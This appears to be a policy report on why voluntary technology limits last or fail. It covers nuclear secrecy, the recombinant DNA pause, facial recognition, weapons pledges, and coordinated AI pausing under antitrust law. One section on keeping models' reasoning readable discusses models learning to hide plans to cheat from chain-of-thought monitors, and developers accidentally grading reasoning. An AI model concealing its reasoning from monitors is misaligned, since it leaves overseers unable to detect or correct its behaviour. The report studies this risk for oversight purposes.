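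Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, nobody was making money from them yet, and any breach was obvious once published. Szilard's plan still failed within six weeks, because one capable team had never agreed to it and he could offer that team nothing in return for waiting.

The second attempt to withhold nuclear research went better. In the spring of 1940, Fermi's group measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that pure graphite could be used in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the result. In June, two physicists at Berkeley still published their discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked scientists to postpone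 publishing the sensitive ones. Soon the government was paying for the research and could insist on secrecy, which Congress wrote into law in 1946.

Withholding Fermi's graphite result may have misled the German project. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which they could get only in small amounts from a plant in Norway. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the American bomb, later blamed Bothe's measurement for this choice. The argument is that Bothe would have known to look for a mistake if Fermi had published.

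The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, explains the choice of heavy water differently. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle had pointed out that impurities could account for Bothe's result, so the army's researchers knew that purer graphite might work. They chose heavy water because they thought it would be cheaper. If Walker is right, they would have learned little from Fermi's figure. The size of the German effort also mattered more than the choice of material. In 1942, the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not come in time to affect the war, and it never paid for anything like the American factories. Secrecy about graphite may have delayed the Germans a good deal or hardly at all.

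In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on the splitting of uranium. He concluded that their governments were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject may alert its rivals in the same way.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, and some feared these bacteria could spread cancer. Biologists could carry on with most other work.

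The letter also set out how the pause should end. It called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to write guidelines. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

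The pause lasted seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. Since no laboratory elsewhere did the work instead, the pause seems to have delayed the whole field for about that long. The riskier experiments were delayed longer because they had to wait for suitable laboratories and weakened bacteria.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who ignored them could lose their grants. In the first well-known violation, the next year, a group at the University of California, San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the episode reached the press and a Senate hearing. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

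The timing was lucky because Asilomar took place more than a year before Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them. Anyone proposing a pause in 1978 would have had to persuade investors as well as professors. Critics complained that the organisers had kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The scientists were settling a fairly narrow question about laboratory accidents, and they expected to resume their experiments soon.

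### Facial recognition and the police

In December 2018, Google announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose facial recognition before working through "important technology and policy questions". Google noted that some other companies had chosen differently. Amazon, for example, was selling its Rekognition system to police forces.

Three more companies restricted facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM dropped its general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon banned police use of its system for a year (AI Business, 2021). Amazon made an exception for customers who used the software to find victims of human trafficking. Microsoft said it would wait for federal regulation before selling to the police (Gadgets 360, 2021).

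Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and on 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely, according to the ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group. Because Amazon had tied the ban to a law that Congress didn't pass, it had no obvious point to resume sales.

Police forces that wanted facial recognition could get it from other suppliers throughout. The best known, Clearview AI, had collected more than three billion photographs from websites and social media, and the New York Times reported in January 2020 that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the preceding year. Older companies such as NEC and Idemia also stayed in the market. The large technology companies probably gave up little revenue. Their restraint may have affected the quality of the tools or the public debate, but any delay in the capability itself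 is hard to find.

Laws did more where legislators passed them. Kade Crockford, who directs the technology programme of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, counted nearly 20 cities that had banned government use of facial recognition by 2021, and a handful of states that strictly limited police use. A city ban binds the police department that buys the software, so it applies whichever company is selling. A 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law also stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private companies in the United States. Crockford adds that technology companies were spending millions of dollars lobbying for national standards, and that civil rights groups disagreed with them about what those standards should be.

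### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google did not renew its contract and adopted AI principles that ruled out certain weapons and surveillance systems, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

Google's pledge not to develop AI weapons still allowed some military work. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, it covered weapons and other technology built or used mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them. Google could still sell the armed forces general computing services, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. After Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon continued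 it with other contractors, including Palantir. The withdrawal may have delayed the programme while they took over, but it did not stop the military from acquiring the capability.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after almost six years and eight months. The removal came weeks after the company's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In its new principles, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). In a blog post, Google's James Manyika and Demis Hassabis said the principles needed updating because the technology had changed so much since 2018, and also cited the need to support the national security of democracies.

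Google didn't need outside approval for the change. Only the employees who had won the pledge could really enforce it, and their influence had probably declined. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The market for military AI had also grown much larger, so Google was giving up more potential revenue each year by keeping the pledge.

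### Realistic images and cloned voices

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It first gave access to a small group of users and put others on a waiting list. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data, and it blocked users from uploading photographs of real people's faces to edit. In May, Google described a similar system, Imagen, but did not release it, partly because of the risk of misuse.

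The start-up Stability AI ended this restraint on 22 August, when it published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ran on a good home graphics card. That was 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, a somewhat shorter wait than for a full-size GPT-2. Stability AI's founder said the computing cost about $600,000, which many companies could have afforded. Users could switch off the safety filter by editing the code, and some were soon making pornographic images of celebrities.

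OpenAI allowed users to edit faces on 19 September and dropped the waiting list nine days later. It cited better safety systems. That may be true, but the waiting list had also become a serious disadvantage against a free rival. The restraint delayed wide access to realistic image generation by at most about four and a half months, and probably less, since OpenAI would have needed time to prepare a public launch anyway.

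OpenAI held back its voice-cloning model for longer, but with less effect. In March 2024, it described Voice Engine, a model first developed in late 2022 that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and gave access only to a few partners. OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities and said it wanted a public discussion before deciding on a wide release. A year later, it was still offering only a limited preview.

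But ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since January 2023, and several free tools were online. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the US communications regulator ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Like the city bans on facial recognition, this rule applied regardless of which company's software the caller used. OpenAI's version may have been easier to use or more convincing than the others, but withholding it could no longer keep voice cloning from the public.

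### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The limit on unreadable reasoning is unusual because most of the companies that could break it employed people who argued for it. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon signed the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, but they did so as individuals, so it did not commit their employers to anything. They mainly asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning was, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

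Companies have gone furthest in limiting how they train models' reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the reasoning of frontier models, because the models may then learn to hide a plan to cheat. A year later, Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, described avoiding this pressure as an "ongoing commitment". They added that, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI would report how well its models could control what appears in their chain of thought, since a model with that control could also hide things.

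Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally broken the rule against showing a model's chain of thought to the system that assigns rewards in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that a technical error did this in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to pressure from rewards, because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

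Redwood Research, a safety organisation, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI then found, with a new automated check, that it had made this mistake too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model the new reports were to cover. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the training had made its models harder to monitor, but it could not rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

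The companies could easily have caught these lapses themselves. Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have looked at 100 random examples of what the reward system received. With 8% of episodes exposed, the chance that all 100 would be clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood Research estimates that one person could build a reliable process for catching such faults in a couple of weeks. Anthropic had less reason to build one because its safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning. Outsiders could not check, and know about the errors only because the companies disclosed them.

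The companies promised much less about the design of their models. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until researchers have other ways to see inside a model. The advice applies only "all else equal", a condition that seldom holds for a company that could cut its costs with a different design.

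The looped design that press reports attributed to GPT-6 Astra that September may be an example. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes information through some of the network's layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text. According to Fortune (2026), it saves computing power at a time when many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

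In response to the reports, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how far it can reason before writing something down, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had signed the 2025 paper with Pachocki, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Hashim reports that some researchers objected to even small steps in this direction because they wanted a norm that no company gives up readable reasoning for performance. Once a developer has taken one step, its rivals and its own engineers can argue about how large the next one may be.

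OpenAI disputes the cause of the decline in Astra's readability, but not the decline. Its researcher Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, attributed it to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture, Gizmodo reported. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, called it "an important decrease in monitorability", according to The Stack. In Astra's system card, which sets out the company's safety tests, OpenAI said it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit". The card did not define that limit, as Gizmodo observed, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has passed it.

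If Korbak is right about the cause, the problem for the limit is harder to solve than one company's choice of design. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, confirmed that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and found that some architecture changes do too. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. They expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

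IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. If a less readable design performed equally well with 5% less computing, a company might forgo the saving to keep a useful safety tool. If the saving were 50%, the company would lose customers to any rival that switched, and goodwill would probably not be enough to keep it from switching too. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the tax is now, but it seems likely to rise as models get better at reasoning without words.

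Reporting has held up somewhat better. OpenAI published the decline in Astra's readability, as the 2025 paper had recommended. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns such reports into filings to the EU's AI Office. But Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that no company covered all four indicators they recommend.

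### Which conditions went with lasting limits

Five conditions might explain why some of these limits lasted longer than others. The table shows how each limit stood on these conditions when it began, and several entries are debatable. The two attempts at uranium secrecy have separate rows, as do images and voices.

| Limit | Few capable groups | Low commercial value | Breaches easy to see | Funder, gatekeeper or law behind it | Agreed way to lift it | What happened |
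|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Failed within six weeks |
| Uranium, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Journals, then government | No | Held until secrecy became compulsory |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, on publication | NIH | Yes | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules |
| Facial recognition for police, 2020 | No | Probably, for these sellers | Partly | Only in some cities and states | Only if Congress acted | Amazon extended its ban, but police bought elsewhere |
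| Weapons, 2018 | No | At first | Partly | No | No | Google dropped it after almost seven years, and others did the work |
| Realistic images, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Over in less than six months |
| Cloned voices, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Only for some uses | No | OpenAI's limit lasted at least a year, with rivals already selling |
| Readable reasoning, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Reporting only | No | Training rule stands after lapses, while readability declines |

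The comparison between the 1939 and 1940 efforts to keep fission research secret is the most informative, because they involved the same subject and many of the same people. In 1939, any team could end the secrecy by sending a paper to a journal. A year later, American journals were checking with a committee before publishing, which made it harder for one dissenter to decide for everybody. These checks don't fully explain why the secrecy held better in 1940, because the war had also changed physicists' minds, and the fall of France that June removed Joliot's team from the race to publish.

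It helped in 1940 and 1974 that few groups had the capability, because a few letters and meetings could reach nearly everyone who mattered. That was not enough in 1939, nor has it been for readable reasoning, where perhaps half a dozen companies lead the field. When many groups have the capability, a limit on one of them hardly affects supply, as facial recognition, voice cloning and military work show. Amazon and OpenAI may even have found their limits easier to keep because rivals met the demand, so few people pressed them to change course.

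A voluntary limit may be hardest to keep when the commercial value of what it rules out grows after the limit is set. Google gave up little when it made its pledge in 2018, and biologists agreed to their pause before there was an industry to object. Keeping such a promise can become expensive within a few years. For a frontier AI developer, that may take only months, because the methods that create a dangerous capability often also make the product better or cheaper.

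Detecting a breach is useful only if somebody can respond to it. Joliot's 1939 paper and Stable Diffusion were both public, but Szilard could do nothing about the paper and OpenAI could do nothing about the model. By contrast, the San Francisco researchers in 1977 depended on NIH funding, and they destroyed their material. Accidental training on a model's reasoning is harder to detect, since a company that wanted to keep quiet about it probably could.

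Only the biologists agreed at the start on how their limit would end. This made the pause easier to join, because nobody was giving up the experiments permanently, and it gave the participants a deadline for writing something better. Amazon's one-year limit was similar, but it depended on a legislature that had not promised to act. Google's pledge had no procedure for changing it, so the company could rewrite it at will. OpenAI's undefined limit on lost readability has the same weakness.

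Six cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions makes a limit last. The recombinant DNA pause roughly met all five, so we can't tell from it which of them made it last. Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose the conditions had no effect, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. A given condition would still match the outcome in at least five of the six cases about 11% of the time (7/64), and at least one of the five conditions would do so about 44% of the time.

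These are also famous cases, known because somebody announced a limit or broke one. If a developer quietly decides against building something and its rivals never think of it, there is no pledge or breach to record. Some of the longest-lasting limits may be of this kind, and a comparison of public promises would miss them.

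## Agreements among developers to withhold together

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research seems to have delayed a whole field because no laboratory stayed outside it. AI developers could try something similar by agreeing to withhold the same capability. The field would then wait until the members lifted the limit or the first developer outside the agreement caught up, whichever came sooner. If the limit postpones every member's work by *D* months,

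delay = the smaller of *D* and *L* + *s* − *r*.

Here *L* is the members' lead over the nearest outsider, *s* is the time that outsider loses because the members hold back, and *r* is the time it gains because they do. In the earlier example, A would arrive in month 10, B in month 13 and C in month 18. If A and B agree to a six-month limit, A arrives in month 16 and the delay is six months. If they agree to twelve months, C arrives first, in month 18, and the delay is only eight months.

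### What the members have to settle

Members have to define the capability precisely enough for rival companies to agree on whether a model has it. For example, a tester can check whether a model completes AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help, but "dangerous hacking ability" is too vague to check.

Members also have to choose the result that triggers the limit. Suppose they run the attack ten times and the limit applies if the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would still pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50 attempts, it would pass about 0.5% of the time. AISI reported a cost of $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 50 attempts would cost about $4,250, so members have little financial reason to run only ten.

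The limit can work only until the non-member closest to developing the capability does so, so its duration depends on which companies join. Members must also agree on what conditions end the limit and who decides when they have been met. If each company can judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, the most optimistic one will resume first, as in the unilateralist's curse. A vote or an outside judge would help if members accept decisions they dislike.

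### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that covers most of these points. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed pause proposal and describes its steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
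4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers have defined.

OpenAI took the first two steps alone with Astra in August 2026. Whether such a pause matters to the field depends on the third step, which no rival announced it was taking.

The scheme starts only after a model has failed, so it can't delay the first arrival of the capability in that model. If A's model fails in month 10, the capability already exists. A six-month pause would keep B from reaching it until month 19 and would keep A from selling it or building on it. To delay first arrival, developers would have to test unfinished models and stop at a warning sign, such as a model completing half the steps of an attack.

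The third step also carries a risk, because anyone who hears of a failed test learns that the capability is within reach. Members have promised not to act on this, but a leak could prompt outsiders, who have made no such promise, to start sooner. The members would also need to define "similar models", or a company with a slightly different design could argue that its model was exempt.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways for developers to pause together. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the contractual version, developers sign a binding agreement to pause. In the shared-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor can see every member's results, so no company has to take a competitor's word or show competitors its models.

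### Why US antitrust law is an obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot justify them. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be promising one another not to build or sell new models.

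A signed agreement to withhold a capability carries the most legal risk. Voluntary pausing carries little, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. An arrangement with a shared auditor is easier to defend than a signed agreement because the companies have no contract with one another, but some risk remains because one company's failed test still stops another company's product.

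A joint pause is credible if the developers commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks it. Each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Legal risk is therefore lowest when one developer pauses alone, which delays the field least, and highest when several pause together, even though each extra participant adds more delay than the last.

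A good motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

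### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

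Amodei expected legal trouble with the second step. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies were already working together on safety measures.

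These positions can be reconciled fairly easily. Companies can share test methods or accept the same kind of evaluator without restricting what anyone builds. The risk rises sharply when they discuss how fast to build, which is the kind of coordination that would delay a capability.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of the essay. They also argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

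The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar conduct by competitors is not enough. The four executives publicly supported the same idea, but they did not settle on a capability, a limit or a date. The companies also kept releasing models all autumn, so it is hard to see what subscribers have lost. But the suit supports Felstead's point about deterrence, because if publicly supporting an idea can lead to a class action within six days, lawyers will be nervous about a signed pause.

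Washington also seemed reluctant to allow such agreements. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the idea "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

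Suspicion of these agreements is reasonable, since leading companies would benefit from one that also kept newcomers from catching up. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Others doubt that companies need even a narrow exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether such cooperation fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

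The Justice Department and the FTC may provide such guidance, as they are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop subscribers or states from suing. A law requiring the pause would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

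On 3 September, five state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and let third parties verify it. Such a framework would be close to the contractual version of coordinated pausing, which is the version most exposed to antitrust suits, and the legislators' statement gives companies no legal protection.

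### What developers have agreed so far

The broadest statement of support for a coordinated slowdown is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the time Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

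The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This probably explains why so many senior people signed. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

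OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By one early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was notably absent. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording is a strength because it won support from people who disagree about how great the danger is. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

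Two months later, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

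The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now promised. By 31 December, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

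Neither document withholds a named capability. The table compares them with coordinated pausing on the points that an agreement has to settle.

| Point to settle | Coordinated pausing | "Pacing the Frontier" | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Dangerous ones that members name | None, though it concerns automated AI research | None |
| Test | Evaluations of frontier models | None | No common test |
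| Trigger | A failed evaluation | None | None |
| Members | Frontier developers | Individual employees, with two companies' endorsement | Six companies |
| How the limit ends | Models meet safety thresholds | No limit to end | No limit to end |
| Who decides | Each developer or a shared auditor, depending on the version | Nobody yet | Each company, with its own auditor and board |

A company could release a more dangerous model every month without breaking any promise in the accord. Nvidia's signature illustrates how little restraint the accord requires. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a dissenter from the September call to slow down, and Nvidia signed the accord less than three weeks later.

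The accord could still make a later agreement easier. If the six companies chose the same auditor, or auditors that ran the same tests, they would have much of what the shared-auditor version needs. The promise to embed evaluators could also help. Altman called that part of Amodei's plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Each company can make this promise separately, so it carries less legal risk than a joint limit.

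### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A developer that is behind may refuse to agree to a limit because it would lose its chance to catch up, but the leader could offer it something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, which Stafford and Trager attribute partly to this help.

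The model has two countries, one of them *G* discoveries ahead. In each period, a country can pay a cost of 1 to do research. Research leads to a discovery with probability *ν* and to an accident with probability *ϕ*, and each accident costs both countries *λ*. An ordinary discovery is worth *α* per period to a country that has it alone, or *α*/2 to each if both have it. Any discovery at the frontier has a probability *θ* of being transformative AI. The country that discovers transformative AI gains *τ* in every later period, and the other loses *κ*.

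Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents also become rarer because only one country does research. If the expected harm from one country's accidents, *λϕ*, is 0.25 per period, each country loses 0.5 per period in a race and 0.25 under the bargain.

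Sharing technology with the laggard would work better than paying it to stop racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

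Whether both sides accept depends on the gap and on *α*, the value of ordinary discoveries. If *α* is low, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any bargain. If *α* is in a middle range and the stakes of winning are high, both sides accept only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, with *α* = 0.9, *ν* = 0.4, *θ* = 0.1, *τ* = 1 and *κ* = 4, they accept only when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one because it might win, and the leader prefers to race when the gap is three or more because it is unlikely to lose. If *α* is too high, the two sides won't both accept at any gap.

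This last condition is a problem for AI, since ordinary advances are already worth a great deal of money. The bargain also depends on the leader having technology it can share without giving away the dangerous kind. Reactor designs are at least partly separable from bomb designs, although critics say civilian help has spread weapons technology. It would be harder to share better coding models without also sharing much of the ability to hack. In 2026, the US government also repeatedly accused Chinese companies of stealing the kind of technology that the leader, if American, would have to share.

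Even a successful bargain may barely delay the field, because the leader keeps working. In the example, a leader researching alone would need 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI (1/*νθ*). Competition from a laggard, starting from a gap of two, would shorten this by only a period or two, since the laggard rarely overtakes. The bargain's main benefits are fewer accidents and less pressure on the leader to hurry. To delay a capability across the field, the leader would have to withhold it too, and share technology to persuade the laggard to accept the same limit.

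### An agreement among American companies alone

The case of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much delay an agreement among American developers could add. After Anthropic restricted the model, the public waited 16 days for a rough equivalent from OpenAI. If every American developer had agreed beforehand to restrict models with that level of hacking ability, the public would have waited 143 days, until Zhipu published GLM-5.3. The agreement would have added about four months, or more if Zhipu had relied on recent American models to build its own.

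When the capability first arrives depends on how far behind the best Chinese developer is. Gan's scenario, in which a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leading country that has halted, fits this case better than it fits one company pausing alone. But a year is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the follower depends heavily on the leader. If Chinese developers depend less on American work, the delay would be closer to the lead itself, which the AI Futures Project put at four to eight months. The delay could be even shorter for general ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released it.

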